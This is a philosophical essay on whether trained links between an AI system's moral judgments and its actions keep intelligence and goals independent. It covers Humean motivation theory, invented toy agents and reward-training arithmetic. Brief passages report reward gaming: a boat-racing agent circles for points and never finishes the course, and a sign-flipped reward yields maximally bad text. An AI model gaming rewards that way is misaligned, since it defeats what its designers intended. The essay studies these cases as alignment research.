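# Whether Learned Links Between Judgment and Action Restore the Orthogonality Thesis at a Higher Level

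## The orthogonality thesis, the objection from motivating judgments, and the reply

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a system could be intelligent to more or less any degree and still have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, a possible agent could sit at almost any point. The thesis matters in AI safety because, if it is true, we can't infer that a machine will want good things from the fact that it is very intelligent.

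Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." In his deliberately silly examples, an AI's sole aim might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values.

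The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. Bostrom grants that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so unwieldy that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. These exceptions matter little to the dispute.

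Bostrom's thesis depends largely on his definition of "intelligence", which covers only general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man might still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

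Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes an objection by the philosophers Müller and Cannon that humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do so as well. The thesis is still disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis for trained systems, arguing that training a very capable means-ends reasoner does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. We should keep Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligent" here. If the word already included caring about the right things, the thesis would be false by definition, but that would not make anyone safer. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that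 an agent that can build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to collect its energy) has the same power whether or not anyone agrees to call it intelligent.

### Belief and motive

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. For example, I may believe that an antibiotic will cure my infection and still not take it if I have no desire to get better.

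Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, splits the theory into two principles. First, action requires a desire, and requires no mental state beyond a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Second, reasoning can change a person's desires only if some desire is already among its premises. What this rules out for beliefs fits on one line. Let B stand for "is a belief", C for "can cause action by itself", and R for "can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs". Then

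∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx)).

No belief can do either thing. Hume's own slogan was that reason is "the slave of the passions".

The Humean theory supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Suppose a superintelligence works out the whole truth about ethics. On the Humean view, it has only gained more beliefs, and it will keep making paperclips unless it already wanted to do what is right, or wanted something that doing right would serve. Bostrom sketches three ways the thesis could hold even if the Humean theory were false. But the theory is the most direct way to argue for the thesis, and many philosophers think the theory is false. They have two main alternatives.

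A besire is a single mental state that both represents how things are and moves its holder to act. If moral judgments are besires, then judging that it would be wrong to break a promise already includes being moved not to break it, and no separate desire is needed. Humeans object that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief ought to change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire aims at changing the world. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Michael Smith concludes that no state can have both directions at once, so besires are incoherent. Margaret Little replies that the two directions can attach to different contents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains. On her view, the virtuous person believes that some state of affairs ought to come about, and in the same state of mind desires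 that it come about. That seems to me to answer the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't show that besires exist. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* raises a different objection, that a new bodily condition can remove the desire while the belief remains, in which case they were separate states.

The other alternative treats beliefs and desires as separate but allows beliefs to create desires. Believing that it is right to keep a promise produces a desire to keep it, and the belief and desire together move the believer to act. Smith holds a view of this kind. He takes an evaluative belief to be a belief about what one would desire if one were fully rational, and he thinks a rational agent acquires that desire because it believes rationality requires it. Smith still counts himself a Humean, since on his account every action comes from a desire paired with a belief. Sinhababu does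 not count him as one, because no desire appears among the premises of the reasoning. Sinhababu's stricter classification is more useful for assessing the orthogonality thesis. The threat to Bostrom's thesis is that a system could reason from beliefs alone to a goal it did not have before, whether or not that reasoning ends in a desire.

### The objection

Call a belief about what is good, right or supported by reasons a judgment; in an AI, the word covers whatever internal state plays that role. If either alternative to Hume is correct, an argument against the thesis opens up. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post, calls it the motivating belief objection. In steps:

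1. A sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at true judgments.
2. Some of these judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent system will have certain motivations.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system will have certain final goals, and cannot have just any.

According to the objection, the goals of capable systems are judgment-driven, meaning that a system has a goal because it judges the goal worth pursuing and would drop it if that judgment changed. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that saw that paperclips were pointless would stop making them.

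Step 1 assumes that truths of this kind exist and that intelligent agents find them. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, supports the second assumption by arguing that a machine whose plans would hurt people must expect resistance, and so must predict human behaviour. Since human behaviour depends on human morality, the machine cannot plan well without coming to understand morality. This argument is open to obvious objections (a machine powerful enough to ignore resistance has no need to predict it), but it ties moral understanding to the narrow kind of intelligence that Bostrom cares about. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, the forum draft of Armstrong's paper, suggested instead that a system may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability may reliably lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong answered that nobody knows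 enough to rule this out or to call it likely.

Step 2 is a form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated to do it, either always (the strong version) or if some condition such as rationality holds (the conditional version). Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 65% towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. He adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so the share who hold both views may be much smaller than those figures suggest.

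The move from 3 to 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a motivation can be weak. If the judgment that killing is wrong motivates a machine slightly, but its interest in paperclips always outweighs that motivation, the premises are true and the machine still makes paperclips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have more or less uniformly rejected the idea that a grasp of morality must produce overriding motivation. The objector therefore needs the relevant judgments to motivate the system strongly as well as reliably, and internalism does not imply that they motivate it strongly.

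How much should one worry about an objection with so many steps? *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post, quotes a sympathiser who is inclined to accept some version of the objection, is uncertain whether it is true, and recommends acting for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true. That policy is sensible, but it doesn't help settle whether the thesis is true.

### The reply

A Humean answers the objection by denying step 2. We can also answer it while conceding much more to the objector, and this answer is a natural one when the reasoner is a trained system.

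Even if judgments move a machine without a separate desire, one can still ask why a particular judgment moves it, and why toward the act rather than away from it. For a trained system, the explanation is that training adjusted its internal parameters until certain internal states had certain effects on what it did. A link is whatever in a system makes a judgment affect what the system does. It has a direction (toward or away from the act) and a strength, which may be zero. On this reply, judgments can motivate, but the system's links determine which ones do, in which direction, and how strongly. Training fixed those links and could have fixed them differently at the same level of intelligence. So intelligence does not settle a system's goals, even when those goals follow its judgments.

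Imagine three systems that all correctly judge a plan to be wrong because it would cause needless suffering. Because of how they were trained, this judgment leads the first system to avoid the plan and the second to pursue it, and has no effect on what the third does. The three would therefore respond to the plan very differently, even though all of them would pass the same ethics exam.

In symbols, write J for a system's judgments, L for its links and G for its goals. The objector thinks that intelligence fixes J and that J fixes G. On the reply, G = f(J, L), so that with J held constant G still varies as L does. What the reply gives up is the word "necessarily" in step 2. A judgment may be enough to move this system, given how training built it, without being enough to move every system that makes it. (A strong internalist will say that the third system does not really judge the plan wrong.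 A Humean will say that the link was a desire all along.)

Bostrom claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Higher-level orthogonality is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any set of links. The second claim implies the first only if changing L while J stays fixed can carry a system across more or less the whole range of goals. Cruelty is easy to reach by reversing the link from judgments about suffering. A passion for paperclips is harder to reach. If the system correctly judges that paperclips have no special worth, either some link must turn that kind of judgment into a passion for paperclips, or the passion must come from something other than a judgment.

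### Four senses of "could have been otherwise"

The reply depends on the phrase "could have fixed them otherwise", and people use such phrases about AI in at least four senses.

The weakest claim is that a system with this intelligence and those links is logically possible. Bostrom's thesis is officially a claim of this strength about goals, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Arbital likewise treats the thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs, which leaves room for particular designs that are compatible with only a few goals.

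The claim that some course of training would produce these links is more demanding. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that an agent can exist in theory from the claim that someone could build it, and admits that his arguments do not prove the second. Dung offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores a system's behaviour and training raises the score. He argues that training can make a system excellent at optimising almost any reward function, even one as simple as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether the broad competence of a superintelligence could also come from such a wide variety of rewards. If it could not, ability would constrain which goals a system could have, and presumably which links too.

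Logical possibility is almost no guide to what training, as developers actually do it, is likely to produce. In *General purpose intelligence* Armstrong predicted that on the eve of the first real AIs the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" as a guide to what to expect. An AI with any goal would remain possible in theory, but the particular methods designers used would make particular goals, or particular errors, likely. He wrote before there were highly capable systems to examine, as there are now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes a related distinction between the claim that intelligence and goals can combine freely in any given environment and the claim that for each combination some environment would allow it, which can be true even if the first claim is false.

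Entanglement also matters for likelihood. Two features are entangled when the available training cannot change one without changing the other. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that sensitivity to ethically relevant features might be hard to remove from a capable system without seriously damaging its general problem-solving. His suggestion concerns what happens by default. It would not affect the logical possibility, but it would greatly change what anyone should expect.

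The last issue is stability, since a system might leave training with odd links and then reflect on them. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, because it will do less to achieve them in future if it stops having them. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because taking it would lead to killings. But Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that has preferences about its own goals. An agent with judgment-driven goals may be another exception, because it holds its goals only on the condition that they are worth holding, and it may apply the same condition to its links.

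Anyone who accepts the claim about likelihood must accept the two before it. Stability is a separate matter, since how likely a link is to form doesn't determine whether it will last. Each case below bears on one or more of the four claims. Thought experiments about a toy agent, or about a superintelligence that knows what is right and does not care, mostly test what is logically possible. Brain injuries in people show whether judgment can occur without motive in at least one kind of working mind. Experiments on language models provide evidence about what training can do and what it tends to do, and the case of an agent that can revise its own links tests stability.

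### What would count as rescue, and what as concession

The reply rescues the thesis if links turn out to vary freely while intelligence stays the same, and widely enough that goals vary with them. Someone could then know that a machine was brilliant, and even that its goals tracked its judgments perfectly, and still know almost nothing about what those goals were without examining its links. The objector would have found a real mechanism inside capable minds but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Armstrong's warning to designers that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals would still hold.

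On the other outcome, the defender concedes conditional convergence. The defender has already granted that judgments move capable systems, so agents with the same links between judgment and action will come to share goals as their judgments improve, provided the judgments themselves come to agree. This is weaker than the doctrine Armstrong argued against in his draft, on which every superintelligence of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals. But the condition might be easy to meet. If developers train on much the same human writing and reward much the same conduct, most of the systems anyone will ever build could have the same links. The objector would then be right about the machines that exist, even though the defender's claim would still be true of exotic machines in the space of possible designs.

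## A small agent whose judgments move it through a trained weight

The reply is easiest to check on an agent simple enough to work out by hand. The one below is invented, and so are its numbers. Suppose an accounting program notices that its company has overcharged a customer. It can report the error or stay silent. It judges how right each act is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and estimates how well the act would pay the company. Reporting gets 0.8 for rightness and −0.3 for payoff, since the company would have to refund the money. Silence gets −0.6 for rightness and 0.5 for payoff. The agent then computes

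score = w × rightness + 0.1 × payoff

and takes the act with the higher score. The number w is the link weight. Its sign is the direction of the link between judgment and action, and its size is the link's strength.

| Link weight w | Score for reporting | Score for silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.55 | reports |
| 0 | −0.03 | 0.05 | stays silent |
| −1 | −0.83 | 0.65 | stays silent |

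All three agents make the same judgments, but they don't all act the same way. The agent with weight 0 stays silent because silence has a slightly higher reward, and it would report if the reward for reporting were 1 instead of −0.3. The agent with weight −1 would stay silent even then, because its judgment that silence is wrong makes it favor silence.

The strength of the link matters as well as its direction. With the original payoffs, any link weight above about 0.057 is enough for the agent to report, but only because so little money is at stake. If silence paid 20, the agent with weight 1 would score silence at 1.4 and reporting at 0.77, so it would keep quiet. An agent with weight 2 would still report, because it would score reporting at 1.57 and silence at 0.8. The agent with weight 1 is motivated to report but doesn't, which illustrates the gap in the objector's argument between having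 a motivation and having a goal.

The example establishes only a modest possibility, because the agent has almost no intelligence. The formula does not depend on where the rightness numbers come from, so a brilliant judge could supply them and w could still be −1. But someone who thinks a brilliant judge could not be built this way will not accept that the formula still applies.

### One step of training

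According to the reply, training sets w. We can model this by letting the payoff weight vary too and starting both weights at zero. The agent chooses by a softmax, a standard rule that turns scores into probabilities, making the higher-scoring act more likely but not certain. The two acts start with equal scores, so the agent initially reports half the time.

Now reward it with 1 for reporting and 0 for silence. A common training rule, REINFORCE, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, changes each weight in the direction that makes the chosen act more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. When this agent reports, the rule pushes the link weight by 0.7, which is the rightness of reporting (0.8) minus the average rightness of the agent's choices (0.1). When it stays silent the reward is 0 and nothing moves. The average push, or gradient, is therefore 0.35. The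 general formula for two acts gives the same answer:

P(report) × P(silence) × difference in rightness × difference in reward = 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 = 0.35.

If we swap the rewards, so that silence earns 1 and reporting earns 0, the last factor becomes −1 and the gradient becomes −0.35. The agent has the same judgments and learns by the same rule at the same speed, but training now moves its weight toward a reversed link.

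Rewarding reporting also puts a gradient of −0.2 on the payoff weight, because reporting pays 0.8 less than silence. After one full step, the agent reports about 66% of the time, and roughly a quarter of its new preference for reporting is an aversion to profit. This aversion arose, without the trainer intending it, because the right act in this one case was also the unprofitable one, so rewarding one rewarded the other. Adding a second case with the same difference in rightness, but in which the right act pays 0.8 more, would cancel the gradient on the payoff weight and leave the gradient on the link at 0.35. So the links a system acquires depend on how its training examples vary as well as on what the trainer rewards.

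The timing of a reward reversal also matters. If an agent already has a link weight of 5 and the payoff weight is back at 0.1, it stays silent only about once in a thousand choices. It therefore hardly ever collects the reward for silence, and the gradient on the link is about −0.0014, some 250 times weaker than at the start. A trainer could avoid this problem by training the agent to imitate examples of silence, which pushes the link down by about 1.4 per example. "Training could have fixed the link otherwise" is therefore a safer claim about an untrained agent than about a trained one, for which it depends on the training method.

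### Correcting a mistaken judgment

Suppose the agent at first rates the rightness of silence at 0.9, perhaps because it believes the customer agreed to the charge. It then learns that the customer did not agree and lowers the rating to −0.6. Its rating for reporting stays at 0.8.

The agent with weight 1 stays silent at first, with a score of 0.95 against 0.77, and reports after the correction. The agent with weight −1 narrowly favors reporting at first (−0.83 against −0.85) and switches to silence after the correction. The agent with weight 0 stays silent both times because its judgments don't affect its actions.

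If a hundred agents with weight 1 are each mistaken about something different, they will come to act alike as they correct their mistakes, because they will be feeding the same numbers into the same formula. This is conditional convergence, and for agents this simple it follows from arithmetic alone. But the example gives the correct figure for silence in advance, so it doesn't show whether capable reasoners would agree about what is right.

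Agents can act alike even if their links differ in strength. Those with weights of 0.1 and 10 would both report this billing error, and would act differently only when doing right required a larger sacrifice. A difference in sign is more serious. The agents with weights 1 and −1 disagreed both before and after the correction. Better moral knowledge improved the conduct of one and worsened the conduct of the other, so anyone who hopes to make a machine safer by teaching it ethics would first need to know the sign of its link.

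Both agents change course when their judgments change, but only the agent with weight 1 pursues things because it judges them worth pursuing. If the objector calls goals "judgment-driven" only when the link points toward what the agent judges good, then agents with such goals already have links of the same sign, and much of their convergence comes from the definition.

### One parameter for both judgment and action

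So far the judgments have stayed fixed while training changed the link. A real network has no such guarantee. Consider a second invented agent, in which 0.8 and −0.6 measure how honest the two acts are, and the agent's judgment of rightness is k × honesty. Its link is fixed at 1, so

score = k × honesty + 0.1 × payoff.

The single parameter k now sets both what the agent judges and what it does. When k starts at zero, rewarding the report gives a gradient of 0.35 on k, and swapping the rewards gives −0.35, as before. If training with swapped rewards continues until k reaches −1, the agent scores reporting at −0.83 and silence at 0.65, exactly the same as the earlier agent with the reversed link. But this agent rates reporting at −0.8 for rightness and silence at 0.6, so when it stays silent, it is acting on a mistaken judgment.

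In this agent, judgment and conduct are entangled, in that no value of k makes it judge that reporting is right and lean toward silence because of that judgment. A designer could remove this restriction by adding a separate link weight, so a reversed link is still possible. But the entanglement changes the likely result of training an agent built like this one.

Something like this design is common in reinforcement learning. Many systems have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, designers often build both into one network with two outputs, so training adjusts the shared parameters for both purposes at once. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) found that when designers separate the two, the actor tends to concentrate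 on information relevant to action, and the critic on value and on how the environment behaves. The parallel is loose, since a forecast of reward is not a judgment of rightness, but it suggests that how freely the links between judgment and action can vary depends partly on architecture.

In an intermediate design, k and w are both trainable, and the agent's conduct depends on their product. If both start at 1, the payoff weight stays at 0.1, and the rewards are swapped, the gradient is about −0.23 on each. Rewards for conduct alone therefore don't determine whether the link or the judgment changes first. Keeping the judgment steady would require something else in the training, such as a separate reward for answering ethical questions correctly.

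The indifferent agent has a link weight w of 0. Because the gradient on k is proportional to w, rewards for conduct do nothing to improve or maintain this agent's judgments. An agent that reliably chooses acts because they are wrong needs accurate moral judgment just as much as a decent agent does. The indifferent agent doesn't need it, so if it judges well, it must have learned to do so for some other purpose, perhaps to predict what people will do.

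### Telling an altered link from an altered judgment

The reply to the objection needs cases in which the judgment stays sound but the link differs. Suppose a developer reverses a system's rewards and it starts behaving badly. If training has altered its judgment, the objector can easily answer that the system is making a mistake and that a more intelligent system would make fewer. If someone corrects the judgment of the agent with k = −1, it will report the error. If training has altered the link, the objector's answer fails because the agent already judges correctly. Only the altered link counts in favour of higher-level orthogonality, whereas an altered judgment is evidence about step 1 of the objection, the claim that intelligent systems arrive at true judgments.

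Conduct alone can't settle which has happened. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general version of the problem. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. Write −p for the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

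(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Someone who competently pursues what she values behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who competently frustrates them. Watching her in more situations doesn't necessarily distinguish the two, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Similarly, the invented agent behaves the same if w and k both change sign, because their product stays the same.

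With a machine, researchers can at least try to measure judgment separately from action. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked language models in one query which act was right and in another what they would do. One training recipe left a gap between judgment and action, while another, applied to the same base model, left none that the test could detect. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, report a probable case of altered judgment, in which narrow fine-tuning made models that rate answers prefer harmful advice to sound advice but lowered their scores on a general benchmark by only about five points. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, point out that a wrong belief, a wrong preference and a failure to turn either into action can look alike from outside and need different remedies.

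Asking a system separately about right and wrong is better than only watching its conduct, but training also shapes the answer. A system could learn to give the approved answer while the state that once did the judging changed. It is also hard to decide what counts as a judgment. In the invented agent, 0.8 is a judgment of rightness because it was defined as one. In a real network, a state that reliably drives the system away from certain acts might look more like a judgment that those acts are wrong. To claim that the link is reversed, a researcher needs some other reason to read the state as a judgment of rightness, for instance that it responds to evidence about harm and deceit as such a judgment should, and that the system relies on it when advising other people.

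### Reward functions and wide-ranging ability

Swapping two rewards in a toy agent is a small example of Dung's claim that training can make a system excellent at optimising almost any reward function. He presents the claim as an analogue of the orthogonality thesis, with the reward function in place of the final goal and skill at maximising reward in place of intelligence. By having a "goal", he means only behaving in a certain pattern.

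Some of his evidence comes from rewards that designers specified badly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained with such a reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers rewarded it for points, and it became very good at getting them, but it never finished the course because it could score more by crashing round in circles.

Dung allows exceptions, such as a reward that comes too rarely to learn from. The agent with a link weight of 5 had this problem when the trainer started rewarding silence. Still, an agent can learn from quite sparse rewards. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, was rewarded only at the end of each game of Go, with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and that this was enough for it to discover new opening sequences.

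Dung's analogue supports free variation in goals better than it supports free variation in links. A reward function scores what a system does, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same rewarded behavior. An agent rewarded for silence might acquire a reversed link from its moral judgments to its actions, a desire for profit, or a habit of never mentioning bills. All three would count as learning the reward function well, but only the first involves a link from moral judgment.

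Dung leaves open whether rewards this varied could also produce the breadth of a superintelligence. The question matters because he thinks that, to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that some abilities can't exist or can't be learned without particular goals.

Silver and colleagues had conjectured that many different rewards could produce broad abilities, because a rich environment demands those abilities for almost any kind of success. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A squirrel rewarded for long life or many offspring would need much the same abilities. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accepts that a single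 numerical reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but holds that other abilities are clearly multi-objective. If that is right, a designer may need several reward signals instead of one. It would not follow that any of them has to be moral, so I don't think the reply helps the objector much.

Dung's question is less pressing for language models because they gain broad ability in a different way. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text and apply rewards afterwards, so the rewards only have to direct an ability the model already has. However, Dung doubts that his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, since the final goal of a system trained in another way is harder to identify. Training on text may also give the model its own links between judgment and action before developers apply any reward.

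*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early accident of this kind. A bug flipped the sign of the reward while the developers were training a text-writing model. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty in the training objective, so training rewarded negative sentiment while keeping the model close to natural language. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The reversed reward redirected an ability the model already had, and the penalty happened to preserve that ability. The output is equally consistent with a reversed judgment and with a reversed link between judgment and action.

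## Roberta and the film: is the link itself a desire?

Suppose a researcher could show that training had reversed the link between a system's judgments and its actions without changing the judgments. A Humean would say that training had given the system a different desire, which Bostrom's thesis already allows. So it matters whether the link between judgment and action has to be a desire. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using the example of a fictional student called Roberta.

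Roberta comes from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). She grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who get brown lung from breathing cotton dust, earn very little, and face employers who use violence and other illegal means to keep unions out. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards, someone suggests promoting a boycott of one of the worst companies, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets at local stores.

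Darwall thinks Roberta's vivid awareness of the workers' suffering can explain this decision without appeal to any desire she had before the film. He allows that she may already want to help when she picks up the leaflets. But he thinks she can have come to want this by considering the workers' situation, without reasoning from an earlier desire.

### The Humean answer

If Darwall is right, Roberta is a counterexample to the second of Sinhababu's two principles, that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. Sinhababu (2009) answers in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* that she already had a desire that other people not suffer.

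His evidence is her shock and dismay. On his account, desires direct attention as well as cause actions. They also cause displeasure when someone learns that what she wants is less likely than she thought, or when she sees vivid images of the opposite. A sheltered person who wanted others not to suffer, and then learned how much suffering there was, would feel just what Roberta feels.

Darwall anticipated an answer like this and raised two difficulties. The first is that Roberta doesn't seem to treat the film as an opportunity to satisfy a wish to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees, but says the relevant desire is that people not suffer. Someone who wants pizza is pleased to see a pizza, but someone who wants people not to suffer is not pleased to find them suffering, and would be content if a third party solved the problem. Darwall also asks why, if Roberta had this desire all along, she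 never thought about suffering or looked for ways to prevent it. Sinhababu replies that he strongly wants his mother to be safe but goes most days without thinking about it, because nothing brings the desire to mind.

He then appeals to simplicity. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust are desires and that they move people to act. If the same process can explain Roberta's behavior, there is no need to add a second one in which beliefs create desires through reasoning.

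Sinhababu's reading of Darwall's original story is convincing, but on that reading the story contains no link from moral judgment to action. Roberta wants people not to suffer, learns that the workers are suffering, and acts. She could do all this without believing that she ought to help.

### May's version of the case

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, changes the story to put the judgment back. His Roberta comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and she helps because of this belief. A Humean can accept both stipulations, since the belief might have its effect by combining with a desire. But the desire that people not suffer no longer fits so well. The most natural candidate is now a desire to do whatever is right. The two explanations look like this:

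- Humean: desire to do whatever is right + belief that helping is right → desire to help → helping
- Rationalist: belief that helping is right → desire to help → helping

A rationalist, in this debate, is someone who thinks such a chain can begin with a belief. Rationalists and Humeans agree about everything from the desire to help onwards, so Michael Smith's best-known argument for the Humean theory doesn't decide between them. Smith argues that to act intentionally is to be in a state directed at a goal, that beliefs aren't such states, and that a desire must therefore be present whenever anyone acts. Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish translation of a 1990 essay, accepts all of this but points out that it doesn't explain where the desire came from.

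Wallace builds on Thomas Nagel's distinction between unmotivated and motivated desires. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, simply arise, while a motivated desire is one a person has for reasons. In Wallace's more exact version, the person's other attitudes justify the desire, and she has it because of them. In his example, a man called Wotan wants to buy groceries because he wants to eat and believes there is no food in the house. Humeans accept this case, since Wotan's reasoning starts from a desire to eat. According to Wallace, they are Humeans because they hold a further principle, which he calls "desire-out, desire-in". It says that reasoning can produce a desire only if it starts from some desire, and that tracing the justifications back always leads to a desire that has no justification of its own.

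Smith tried to derive this stronger principle from the same premises. He argued that having a reason means having a goal, so whatever gives someone a reason for a desire must itself be a desire. Wallace objects that this would make every reason for a belief a desire as well, which is plainly false. He claims to have shown only that Smith's argument leaves open the possibility of reasoning from belief alone to desire, not that anyone ever does so. His own position depends on the norm of rationality that we should desire things to the extent that we judge them desirable. According to a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he is careful not to replace this norm with a basic desire to be rational, because such a desire would be just as arbitrary as any other.

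May also argues that Humeans have the burden of proof, because people constantly explain their actions by citing only a moral belief. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, explained why he wanted a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison over a 1969 concert, he said that he just thought it was the right thing to do. May searched the web and found about 35 million results for phrases like "because it was the right thing to do" and about 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing". This evidence is weak and should count as little more than a tie-breaker, which is all May claims for it. People also say that they took an umbrella because it was raining, and nobody infers that they had no desire to stay dry.

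May's more important point concerns people who, unlike Roberta, believe that they ought to help but feel no inclination to do so. The Humean says that they lack the desire to do what is right. May says that they lack a disposition to go from believing an act right to wanting to do it, and he warns against calling this disposition a desire. A desire has a content, some state of affairs that the person is trying to bring about, and her further desires serve that goal. A bare tendency to pass from one state to another doesn't specify any goal. If every such tendency counted as a desire, the Humean theory would be true of anything that acts, but only because "desire" had come to mean "whatever makes it act". Sinhababu also wants to avoid this, so he describes desire in enough detail that the theory could be false.

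### The tortoise

One argument seems to show that links can't all be desires. It is modelled on Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept a conclusion, Z, that follows from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. It asks Achilles to write down a third premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. It accepts C as well, and then asks for a fourth premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise can accept them all without accepting Z.

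Let J be Roberta's judgment that she ought to help and M her motive to help. Suppose J can't produce M unless she also has D₁, a desire to do what is right. If every step to a motive needs a further desire, then getting from J and D₁ to M requires D₂, a desire to act on D₁ whenever a judgment like J shows her how. Getting from J, D₁ and D₂ to M then requires D₃, and so on. However many desires she adds, she always needs another before she can have M. Since people do act, some step must happen without a further desire.

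The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle which step that is. A rationalist can say it is the step from J to M, while a Humean can say it is the step from J and D₁ to M. Sinhababu builds the Humean answer into his account of desire, on which anyone who actively desires something and believes that an act would bring it about will have some motivation to do the act. Both theories need a bare disposition, but the Humean needs only one kind, while the rationalist needs that kind for Wotan and his groceries and another for Roberta. That gives the Humean a small advantage in simplicity, though May doubts that it matters much in psychology, where researchers who began with a single kind of memory now recognise several different kinds.

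May also gives a regress argument of his own, about where desires come from. If every desire must come from an earlier one, so must Roberta's desire to do what is right, and there is no first desire. Humeans must therefore allow that some desires just come into existence, perhaps through upbringing. May asks why a belief couldn't produce the desire to help in the same way.

A Humean has a better answer than May allows. Sinhababu's second principle denies that a desire could be the conclusion of reasoning from beliefs alone. A belief could still cause a desire in some other way, as a blow to the head might. So the disagreement is over whether the step from J to M is reasoning, and counting steps won't settle that. Humeans use the tortoise too. Simon Blackburn's tortoise agrees that it prefers lettuce to souvlaki, that the moment to choose has come, and even that its preference is the right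 one, but it still doesn't choose. *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010) also applies Carroll's regress to practical inference and sides with the Tortoise, concluding that no norm can move the mind by itself.

Nagel says that if someone regularly follows a rule of logic, we can say she believes the rule, but whatever explains her inferences also explains that belief. The same may be true of Roberta. After ten years of watching her do what she thinks right, her friends could truthfully say that she wants to do what is right, but they might only be describing her disposition. So even if she has the desire, it doesn't follow that the desire is the link.

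### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on any radio he believes is off. In May's retelling, the man isn't hoping to hear something and doesn't mind silence. He believes the radio is off, so he wants to turn it on, and he does. May thinks that this belief and desire cause the act without making sense of it, because they don't show anything he saw in its favour.

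If training can attach more or less any response to any internal state, then the judgment "this act is wrong" might trigger a response in a machine without giving it a reason to act, just as "this radio is off" does in the man. The defender of the reply would then have conceded less than it seemed, because the objector meant that judgments move capable minds the way Roberta's belief moves her, by showing her why she should act.

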